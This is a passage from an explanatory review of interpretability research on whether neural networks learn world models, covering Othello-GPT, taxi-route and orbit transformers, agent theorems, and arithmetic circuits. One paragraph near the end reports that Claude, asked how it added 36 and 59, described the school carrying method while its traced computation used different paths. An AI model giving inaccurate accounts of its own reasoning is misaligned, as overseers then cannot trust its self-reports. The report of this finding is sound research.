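| Pythia-2.8B | 77% / 81% | 1,192 km | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 89% / 90% | 758 km | 0.36 |

Vectors for individual people came even closer to Llama-2-7B's result, explaining 80% of the variance in year of death against the model's 82%. So word associations can produce a large part of what Gurnee and Tegmark found. For example, names of places further east have vectors closer to British spellings such as "organising", and names further west are closer to "ucla" and "anaheim".

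High scores also require little knowledge of geography. Guessing the average coordinates of each place's country would explain 96–97% of the variance. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, the predictions from every source were worse than guessing the missing continent's average coordinates.

The language models still have an advantage that the variance figures only partly show. Pythia explains about as much variance as the vectors for individual places, but its typical error is half as large. Barenholtz also removed from Llama-2's activations everything a linear function could predict from the country, along with the remaining structure shared with the static vectors. A new probe trained on what was left still ordered places within a country roughly correctly from north to south, with a correlation of 0.46. Barenholtz notes that the language models' advantage could come from richer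 word associations or from something else, and doesn't conclude that they lack world models.

A mathematical result supports the same conclusion as the static vectors. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves that simple co-occurrence statistics lead word-vector models to arrange cyclic time in a circle, historical time along a curve and places on a curved sheet. These predictions also held in a range of larger models.

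Whether the maps count as learned also depends on what "the data" means. If it means the input, here just a name, the maps do seem to count as learned. The average of Llama-2's input vectors for the tokens of a name explains only 53–60% of the variance in coordinates, so the layers add a great deal. If it means the training text, much of the map could already be recovered by counting words, and only the finer detail might go beyond what those counts provide.

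### From states to rules of change

All these criteria concern the state of a world at one moment. *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) ranks a static map below a clockwork model and a simulator, and these criteria test only for the map. The paper uses an old example in which Janet wants to buy Jack a top and Penny tells her that he already has one. A map of this world would record that Jack has a top. A clockwork model would change the count to two if the story went on to say that Janet bought another. A simulator could also work out what Jack would have if she bought him a kite instead.

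*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines a game as a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal, and a rule for how each move changes the board. The definition helps to place Othello-GPT on this scale. The editing experiments show that Othello-GPT can predict which moves would be legal if a disc were a different colour, but they don't show that it can keep track of how later moves would change that altered board.

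Othello-GPT apparently works out each board position from the whole list of moves. It probably doesn't update the board once for every move, because that would take about 60 layers and it has eight. Nanda and colleagues found that it also represents which discs the latest move flipped. When they changed this information, the network's predictions changed broadly as expected, with an average of 0.486 errors instead of 1.686.

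Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules more directly, partly because earlier work had found that networks trained on championship games can treat identical boards differently. When they let Othello-GPT play 1,000 games against itself by drawing from its own predictions, 885 were legal from start to finish. They then replaced single moves in existing games with illegal ones of three kinds:

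- a disc on an occupied square
- a disc on an empty square where it encloses nothing
- a move that would be legal only for the other player

A linear probe on the activations just after the move distinguished legal from illegal moves 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second probe, which also classified the kind of violation, was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was least accurate on occupied squares, although that rule is the simplest to state.

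Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without training on labelled examples. They measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next:

dₜ = |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The steps tend to be shorter than usual after an illegal move. A score based on step length ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, or 75% after a sparse autoencoder decomposed the activations. At the threshold that worked best overall, the score wrongly flagged 37% of legal moves as illegal. These results are correlations, and Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

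Chawla and colleagues instead changed the rules, training each network on a mixture of ordinary Othello and one variant. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs in an enclosed row. If black encloses four white discs, all four turn black in ordinary Othello, but the middle two stay white in NoMidFlip. The same list of moves can therefore lead to two different boards, and a network that predicts both games well has to take account of both boards.

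The networks predicted both games almost perfectly, and they mostly used one representation for both boards. Editing the representation of the NoMidFlip board with directions that probes had found for ordinary Othello worked nearly as well as using directions found for NoMidFlip. The difference in how the networks treated the two games came mainly from a few components in the fourth and fifth layers. Before any move had revealed which game was being played, 48% of the probability that the network assigned to moves legal in only one of the games went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Changing the activations of those components could raise that share to 68% or lower it to 1%.

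In another variant, Iago, the rules are the same as in ordinary Othello but each token stands for a different square. Matching directions in the network's representations of the two games had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, which rose to 0.98 after a single rotation in each layer. A rotation in 512 dimensions can line up even unrelated directions fairly well, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the procedure with random directions and got 0.68. The much higher figure for the real directions suggests that the network represents the structure of the game in a way that doesn't depend on which token stands for which square.

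A third variant, DelFlank, shows that a network's world model can be accurate on some inputs and much less accurate on others. In DelFlank, enclosed discs disappear instead of changing colour, and players can move to any square next to one of their own discs. Some long lists of moves are legal in both DelFlank and ordinary Othello but almost never come up in random DelFlank games. On these lists, a probe in the fifth layer read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%, although it read the DelFlank board well in typical DelFlank games. Pushing the second layer's activations towards DelFlank raised the 67% to 77%. Representing the DelFlank board accurately on these lists would barely improve next-move prediction, because such a list almost certainly comes from an ordinary game.

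## Must a world model be consistent across everything the model does?

A network can meet the criteria of Li and colleagues and still produce outputs that no accurate model of its world would allow. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition based entirely on behaviour, which applies to worlds with a finite number of states, such as board games, street maps and some logic puzzles. A network recovers such a world if, after every possible history, it allows exactly the legal continuations.

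### Histories and continuations

For example, a travel card might hold at most two rides. The token R means the owner takes a ride, and T means the owner tops the card up to two rides. Topping up is always legal, but a ride is legal only if at least one is left. The card starts full, so RRTR is a legal history and RRR is not.

This world has three states: two rides left, one, or none. It is a deterministic finite automaton, which means that it has a finite number of states and that the current state and the next token determine the next state.

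The histories R and TR both leave one ride on the card, so the same continuations are legal after both. Histories that lead to different states must differ in some continuation, but the difference may take more than one token to appear. For example, R and T are both legal next whether one ride is left or two. The continuation RR separates these two states, since it is legal with two rides left but not with one. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, guarantees that such a continuation exists for any two states of an automaton that has no more states than it needs.

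A test of single next tokens can therefore miss serious faults. Suppose card owners choose at random between the legal options, and a 2-gram model learns from their records. After R, the next token is T two thirds of the time, because the owner of an empty card has to top it up. The model's top prediction after R is T, which is always legal, and both tokens are legal after T, so its top prediction is always legal. But the model can't distinguish a card with one ride left from an empty one, and it gives a third ride in a row a probability of 1/3.

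Vafa and colleagues measure consistency with pairs of histories. For each pair, they look for the shortest continuations that are legal after the first history but not after the second. They also look for the shortest ones that the network allows after the first but not after the second. Then

recall = the share of the true differences that the network reproduces

precision = the share of the network's differences that are real

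Two histories that lead to the same state have no true differences, so precision is 0 if the network treats them differently in any way and 1 if it doesn't. The average over many such pairs is the compression score. For histories that lead to different states, the average precision and recall are called distinction precision and distinction recall. Networks give every token some probability, so a continuation counts as allowed only if each of its tokens has a probability above a set threshold, usually 1%.

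We can compute these scores for the 2-gram model and for a second model that is right everywhere except that it refuses a ride after the exact history TR. For compression, take one pair of histories for each state:

| State | Histories | 2-gram model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rides left | RT and RRT | 1 | 1 |
| One ride left | R and TR | 1 | 0 |
| None left | RR and RTRR | 1 | 1 |
| Compression score | | 1.00 | 0.67 |

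For distinction recall, take RT, TR and RR, which leave two rides, one and none:

| Histories | Shortest true difference | 2-gram model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT and TR | RR | 0 | 1 |
| RT and RR | R | 0 | 1 |
| TR and RR | R | 0 | 0 |
| Distinction recall | | 0.00 | 0.67 |

The 2-gram model gets perfect compression because it allows everything after every history, so the two measures have to be used together. The second model also shows how recall and precision differ. It already separates RT from TR at the continuation R, although R is legal after both, so its precision on that pair is 0 even though its recall is 1.

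### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each route in their data lists an origin, a destination, a series of moves in eight compass directions, and an end token. They trained transformers from scratch on three kinds of route: shortest paths between the endpoints of real taxi rides, shortest paths with simulated traffic, and random walks.

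The networks did very well on ordinary tests. For new pairs of origin and destination, 96–99% of their routes were legal, and 97% of the routes from the first network were the shortest possible. The other measures gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Legal next move | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
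| With traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Some of these scores make the network's map look worse than it is. A pair of histories fails the compression test if even one of 30 sampled continuations fails. If failures were independent, a network that treated 97.7% of continuations consistently would still fail on half of the pairs, so a score of 0.50 doesn't mean that half of the map is wrong. A perfect navigator trained on shortest paths would also score badly on distinction recall despite having a perfect map, because it would give almost no probability to legal moves that lead away from the destination.

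The scores also depend on the threshold. Lowering it from 1% to 0.0001% raised the random-walk network's compression score to 0.99 but cut its distinction recall to 0.11. No tested threshold gave the network high scores on every measure.

To show the fault, the researchers drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes. Their program kept the real intersections and added an imaginary street only when a route made no sense without one. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers. When the researchers instead added random errors to legal routes at the same rate, the map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

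The researchers tested how the networks handled detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen move with another legal one and letting it continue. Replacing 1% of moves with random legal ones reduced the shortest-path network's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The random-walk network still produced 97% valid routes when half of its moves were replaced at random. Its share fell to 51% when three quarters of its moves were replaced with the legal move to which it assigned the lowest probability.

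They also tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about whether a further clue was possible. Its compression score was 0.21, and the eight models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, scored between 0.08 and 0.53.

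### Random games and championship games

The same measures separate the two versions of Othello-GPT more sharply than earlier tests did. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 for both distinction measures. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, 0.65 for distinction precision and 0.27 for distinction recall.

The championship scores are hard to interpret for the same reason as the shortest-path scores. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so a network that imitates them may give a legal move less than 1% probability without misjudging the board. Two openings that reach the same board may also come from players with different habits, which would justify different predictions about later moves.

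Detours provide better evidence, because they test only whether moves are legal. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the championship network completed a legal game only 5% of the time, compared with 97% for the network trained on random games. They conclude that networks learn more of a world's structure from random data than from real data. But the championship collection is also much smaller, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the variety of the games and how much from their number.

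### Learning from a little new data

A network could be consistent in the task it was trained on but not use the same states in a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this by training a network further on a small new dataset and examining how it generalises. Many rules fit a small dataset, so the network's predictions for other inputs show its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to extend data in some ways rather than others.

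One Othello test assigns each board position a random label of 0 or 1 and trains the network on 100 labelled lists of moves. A network that generalises from the board should make the same prediction for two lists that reach the same position. The scores come from repeating this with 100 sets of labels, and are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves gave no advantage on either measure.

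Learning the game did help with other new tasks, however. Accuracy at judging which colour has more discs was 96% with earlier training on Othello and 75% without it. Vafa and colleagues found that the network tended to group boards with the same legal next moves, as did Mamba networks. They also took Mamba networks that already predicted Othello moves and trained them to output the whole board. These networks often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

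In their main experiment, they simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that each planet stays where it is.

According to Newton, the motion depends on the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies. The researchers trained the network further on small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of these quantities. It often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. They then trained it to predict the force between planet and star, which Newton's law gives as

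F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best matched the network's predictions on each of five random samples of solar systems. It returned a different formula each time, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When a simple method that had access to the true state made the predictions, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

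The strange formulas show that the network didn't extend the force data according to Newton's law. A search of this kind fits whatever errors a sample contains, so we would expect poor predictions to produce different formulas even if the network doesn't contain five laws of gravity.

Vafa and colleagues compare the network to Johannes Kepler, who discovered that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. His discovery was enough to predict where planets would be, but it didn't explain why they moved that way or help with other problems. Newton's laws imply Kepler's ellipses and apply to forces and many other kinds of motion.

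A smaller test used o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text surely included Newton's law. Each model was given 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, and most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, so it is weak evidence even about the models of 2025.

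### Kepler, Newton and the choice of input

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the orbit result to the way the network received positions. The 2025 experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The tokens started with random vectors, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly. The best linear fit from the trained vectors to a coordinate explained 86% of the variance, and nearby positions were badly jumbled. The network therefore couldn't locate a planet precisely enough to work out its distance from the star.

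Liu and colleagues instead trained networks on the coordinates themselves, with one planet moving around a fixed star, and added noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to cope with small errors. The results then depended heavily on how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes explained 99.8% of the variance in the size and shape of the ellipse, but only about 90% of the variance in the force. With two positions, they explained about 90% for the ellipse and 99.9% for the force. Liu and colleagues call the networks with 100 positions Keplerian and those with two Newtonian.

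The Keplerian networks predicted orbits more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training only for prediction therefore does little to favor computing forces in a network with a long context.

The probe result for two positions is less surprising than it may seem. If the time step Δt is short, the next position is approximately

xₜ₊₁ ≈ 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + aΔt²

where a is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that predicts xₜ₊₁ well from the other two positions must compute something close to the force, so the task nearly guarantees that a probe will find it. Liu and colleagues also didn't repeat the test with small new datasets. It is therefore unclear whether their Newtonian network would generalise from a few known forces any better than the 2025 network did.

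### What a capable agent must have learned

A theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. *General agents contain world models* proves that any agent able to reach a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, meaning the probabilities P that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

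The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities must not change over time, it must be possible to get from any state to any other, and the agent must be able to see the state. The agent receives a goal, which may consist of up to n steps in a fixed order or offer a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

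The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability. We can offer the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: the door opens at most k times in 100 presses, or it opens more than k times. The agent has to commit itself to one of them with its first action. A competent agent will choose the more likely one, so if its choice switches when k is about 30, the probability is about 0.3. The error in the recovered value P̂ is at most

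|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an event with a probability of 0.5, goals of up to 101 steps and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the error could be nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore be highly competent without having learned much about rare events.

The requirement for several steps is essential. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities, because it only needs to rank the actions.

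They tested a simplified version of the method on an agent in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell as the agent learned to reach longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, a 2026 follow-up, extends the result to environments the agent can only partly observe.

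The theorem is consistent with the failures of the taxi and orbit networks. It doesn't apply to the orbit network, which doesn't choose actions or pursue goals. The taxi networks do produce routes to a destination, but they have to infer their position from earlier moves, and they often fail after detours. They fail at too many goals to meet the theorem's main condition.

The theorem also establishes less than its title may suggest. It shows that someone could work out the probabilities from the agent's choices, but not that the agent represents them anywhere or uses them to plan. The theorem would also apply to a huge table that listed a good action for every history and goal.

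### A good map and a lost taxi

Li and colleagues argue that a world model requires more than perfect behaviour, and explicitly contrast their definition with that of Vafa and colleagues. Their example is a look-up table for tic-tac-toe. The game has fewer than a million possible lists of moves, so a table could store the legal continuations for all of them. It would pass the behavioural test, because it would score 1 for compression and distinction and make no errors after detours, but it would fail the internal test because it would contain no representation of the board.

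By contrast, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk taxi network. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, they could read the taxi's position from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. They also changed the represented position from one intersection to another. Both intersections were one move from the destination, but in different directions. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then output the right move for the new position, compared with 8% when they inserted the representation of a random intersection.

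The network also represented the streets. When the researchers inserted an intersection into the activations and then gave the network a move, the representation of the correct next intersection grew most for 77% of the streets. This is good evidence, but weaker than the evidence for intersections.

The errors came mainly from how the network tracked its position on this map. It represents thousands of intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their representations overlap. If the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for another intersection can become stronger and lead to an illegal move. The signal for the true position was weakest when a taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary routes and 5.4% in the routes used to draw the implied map.

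Overlap between representations is less harmful than it could be, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar representations. If the network confuses two of them, its next move is still legal. Grouping by legal moves therefore makes a good map more robust here, although in the Othello network it looked like a sign of a missing world model.

The interpretation of the compression result changes most in light of this work. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories that led to the same place, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the network represented the correct intersection after both histories. The failures came later, along difficult continuations. When they moved the destination further away without changing the histories, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A low score therefore doesn't show that the network represented the two histories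 as leading to different places.

But their explanation is incomplete. When they strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of detour routes that reached the destination rose from 63% to 72%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. If weak position signals were the whole problem and this fix fully repaired them, both figures should have come much closer to 100%. The good map is also specific to the network trained on random walks. In the network trained on shortest paths, the researchers could reliably read only 13% of the intersections, so the internal and behavioural tests agree for that network.

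Whether the random-walk network has a world model depends on whether the term covers only the map or also the ability to use it reliably. Li and colleagues allow for a world model that works only on some inputs and alongside heuristics, which suits the study of how a network produces its outputs. Someone who wants to rely on a network's directions during roadworks needs the consistency that Vafa and colleagues measure, which a good map alone does not provide.

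Complete consistency is too strict a requirement, though. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) points out that no method can be guaranteed to learn exactly the right set of legal sequences from examples alone, even for finite automata. It uses a weaker standard, soundness, which requires the network to always produce a legal continuation but not to allow every legal one. A shortest-path navigator could meet this standard while giving no probability to legal but pointless turns.

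Changes in training can also make networks more consistent. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens at once improves compression on the shortest-path data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. In the comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, this raised probes' accuracy at predicting the next intersection from 82% to 95%, but raised detour success only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

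Both of those networks were much narrower than the original random-walk network, with 384 numbers per vector instead of 1,600. Even without the extra training objective, the narrow network handled detours better than the original (77.5% against 63.1%). Its map was no better, though, and its compression score was almost the same.

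## Does a collection of heuristics differ from an algorithm?

Finding a board or a street map in a network's activations doesn't show how the network keeps it up to date. The network might apply one procedure to every move, or it might apply many small rules that each handle a few cases. Interpretability researchers call the second arrangement a bag of heuristics. Each rule responds to a limited pattern in the input and raises or lowers the scores of some possible outputs. The network adds up these changes and picks the output with the highest total. The rules don't need to run in any particular order, and no part of the network carries out a general procedure.

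*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses the example 226 − 68. Suppose one rule gives a point to every answer from 150 to 180, another to every answer that ends in 8, and a third to every answer that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Then 168 and 178 get two points each, and only the correct answer, 158, gets all three, even though none of the rules performs subtraction.

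A stronger hypothesis is that all computation in neural networks consists of heuristics, so that anything resembling an algorithm is really a large collection of them. Nikankin and colleagues argue only that models do arithmetic this way, though they suggest that the same could be true of other reasoning tasks.

A bag of heuristics can be perfectly reliable within a fixed range, like the adding program that combines a rough estimate with a last digit. So accuracy within such a range can't distinguish a bag of heuristics from an algorithm.

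### Rules inside Othello-GPT

In 2024, Jennifer Lin and three colleagues looked for the rules that Othello-GPT, the network trained on lists of Othello moves, uses to work out the state of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which continued this work, gives an example. If the latest move is A4, and B4 and C4 hold discs, a neuron in an early layer pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule is sometimes wrong because it ignores the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, but later layers usually correct the mistake.

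Lin's team also found rules for legal moves. A new disc has to enclose the opponent's discs in a straight line. An 8 × 8 board has 1,036 lines of three or more squares, counting each direction separately, and each line gives one pattern that makes a move legal. In three of the later layers, they found neurons that respond almost exactly when one of a small group of these patterns is on the board. Together, the groups covered about three quarters of the patterns. Their best guess was that the network uses a bag of heuristics, though they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm working alongside it.

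Singh and colleagues tested how well simple rules describe the neurons by fitting a decision tree to each one. A decision tree predicts a neuron's activation from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether E2 holds an opponent's disc. Each prediction used at most four questions. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

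When they replaced well-described neurons with the trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Deleting the same neurons made it much less accurate. They then ran a more specific test on each of the 60 squares where a player can move. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row, and deleted the neurons whose trees matched the first pattern. If the trees are right, the move should become much less probable when only the first pattern makes it legal, but not when only the second does.

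On average, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of positions with the first pattern and 1.5% of positions with the second. Without the 12 squares around the centre, the figures were 7.7% and 0.76%. This tenfold difference is good evidence that these neurons do roughly what their trees describe. But the move kept at least 1% of its probability in more than 90% of positions, so the network must also have other ways to find legal moves.

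Some neurons that the trees describe badly may follow longer rules. A move that encloses three discs depends on five squares, one more than a tree can test. But Singh and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Jim Maar, who found "flip" circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to later ones and don't work by rules of this kind. Othello-GPT therefore seems to be partly a bag of heuristics and partly something more distributed. This counts against the strong hypothesis, at least if each rule has to be a neuron.

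### Procedures without loops

Othello-GPT's design may also make it look more like a bag of heuristics than it is. An ordinary program can check every square by repeating one piece of code, but Othello-GPT passes its input through its eight layers only once and can't repeat a step this way, so it needs a separate copy of the check for each place on the board.

Schoolbook addition would look similar in such a network. A carry enters a column whenever some earlier column adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to at least 9. In 357 + 643, for example, the units add up to 10 and the tens and hundreds to 9 each, so a carry reaches the thousands. A circuit can check all the cases at once, without working from right to left. It needs 6 checks for three-digit numbers and 21 for six-digit numbers. Someone who examined the six-digit circuit one part at a time would find 21 local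 checks and no sign of a procedure, although the carry rule above describes them all.

A circuit of fixed size accepts inputs of only one length, so a general method requires a different circuit for each length. Theorists call the series of circuits uniform if a single program can generate them all. By analogy, a network has something like an algorithm if a short description generates its rules, and only a bag of heuristics if training had to find each rule separately. An Othello network for a 10 × 10 board would have 2,256 lines to check, compared with 1,036 on an 8 × 8 board, but the rule for a legal move would be the same. The trees of Singh and colleagues describe neurons one at a time, so they don't show how far the rules in Othello-GPT follow a common template.

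### Neurons that vote for an answer

Nikankin and colleagues looked for rules in language models that had learned arithmetic only as a by-product of predicting text. They studied Llama 3 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). The problems used the four basic operations on numbers from 0 to 300, and every number was a single token.

The researchers first replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different problem, to see which components affected the answer. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention components copied the numbers and the operation to the last position, and the small networks in the later layers then produced the answer. When they replaced the activations of all other components with averages, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. In the later layers, about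 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

They then plotted how strongly each important neuron responded to every pair of numbers. One neuron responded when the sum was between roughly 250 and 260, and another when either number left a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. For each operation, they matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one such rule.

That 91% is less impressive than it sounds. A neuron counted as a match if a rule applied to at least 60% of the problems the neuron responded to most strongly. The list of candidate rules was also long, with 249 about remainders alone, and as with Nguyen's n-gram rules, a long list makes it easier to find a match for almost anything.

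The interventions are better evidence. Deleting all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on problems where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The drop was generally smaller on other problems. In another test, deleting neurons whose rules applied to a particular problem hurt performance far more than deleting the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. So the neurons do contribute to the answers their rules support, and several rules support each answer.

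Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong to test whether its errors came from having too few applicable rules. On average, more rule-following neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, but their total support for the correct answer was slightly lower. This suggests that the errors come from how strongly the rules support the correct answer.

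### Numbers on a dial

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the same GPT-J and Pythia models, along with Llama 3.1 8B, and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They began with how the models represent numbers, instead of with individual neurons. For whole numbers a from 0 to 99, they approximated the activations by a fixed linear function of

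B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first entry places the numbers along a line. Each cosine-sine pair places them around a circle, with one full turn every T numbers. Combining the line with a circle gives a helix.

Adding two numbers on a dial means adding their angles. For 36 + 59, the ten-number dial has 6 at 216° and 9 at 324°. These add up to 540°, or one and a half turns, which points to 5. The hundred-number dial has 36 at 129.6° and 59 at 212.4°, which add up to 342° and point to 95. The ten-number dial can't distinguish 95 from 85. The hundred-number dial easily can, but 95 and 96 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise could cause one to be mistaken for the other.

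To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum, changed the first number, and then inserted the helix formula's version of the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21. Inserting the actual activations raised it by 8.34, so the formula recovered 86% of the full effect. A general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no real effect, and deleting the helix from the activations did about as much damage as deleting all the activations.

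They then traced how GPT-J computes the sum. Attention moves the two helices to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The small networks in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. About 1% of the model's neurons are enough to get 80% of the problems right. When the researchers replaced the inputs to those neurons with sums of waves, the model kept roughly 75% of that performance.

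The representation may help with precision. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of numbers. The fit was almost perfect, but using the line alone to add gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100. GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

They found the helices for the two numbers and for their sum, but could not isolate the step that produces the sum's helix from the other two. The sum's helix also had less effect in Llama, which they think probably uses additional methods.

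### Two paths to 95

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network, whose features are mostly inactive, to imitate the small networks in the model's layers. They then worked out which active features influenced which others.

They found two parallel paths. One leads from features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to a feature for sums near 92. The other leads from features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This closely resembles the adding program that combines an estimate with a last digit. Suppressing the features for the rough sizes of the two numbers weakened the first path but did not affect the last-digit path. Suppressing the feature for 6 + 9 spread the model's predictions over a range of about five numbers.

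The rule for 6 + 9 is narrow, but the model uses it widely. The same feature was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in references to scientific papers. In one reference, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995, and replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added the numbers, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. The trace contains no such step, but the trace is incomplete, because even the largest version of the second network reproduced the original's activity with an error of about 22%.

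### One neuron, two descriptions

The dial and the bag are partly two descriptions of the same neurons. Suppose a neuron's input is

cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10)

This value is 1 when the sum ends in 5, 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and 0.31 when it ends in 3 or 7. If the neuron responds only to values above 0.5, a plot of its activity will show a simple rule that it fires for sums ending in 4, 5 or 6. A wave that repeats every two numbers gives a rule about odd and even sums, and one that repeats every hundred gives a rule about a range. Many of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found are what we would expect from neurons that respond to waves like these.

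Unlike a list of rules, the dials explain why so many of the rules concern remainders after division by 2, 5 or 10. But they don't explain a neuron that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama, which responds to differences divisible by 8, because the helix has no dial with eight numbers. Some features in Claude respond to answers that begin with particular digits, which a wave can't describe well either.

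The disagreement is about the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. If a model adds angles with a formula, one operation handles every pair of digits. If it uses a memorised table, the angles only store the numbers, and the model has to learn each of the 100 pairs of digits separately. Both methods would produce a helix for the sum, but an intervention could distinguish them. Damaging one table entry should affect only sums with those last digits, while damaging a formula should affect many pairs of digits in a regular pattern.

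The result for 6 + 9 in Claude is evidence for a lookup table. However, the tracing method is designed to find features that are rarely active, so it may split a continuous computation into what look like separate table entries. The researchers acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

### From memorising to a formula

The best evidence that a network can learn the formula comes from a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping round to 0 after 112. For example, 70 + 60 is 130, which wraps round to 17. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions.

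The model soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on unseen questions. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen questions rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement called grokking. Swapping fragments, in the sense defined by Chang and colleagues, can't explain this improvement. Two different numbers never give the same answer when added to the same third number, so no two fragments are interchangeable, and every unseen question is outside coverage.

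The network represents each number by its cosine and sine at five frequencies, w = 2πk/113 with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To add two numbers it uses the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then scores each possible answer c with

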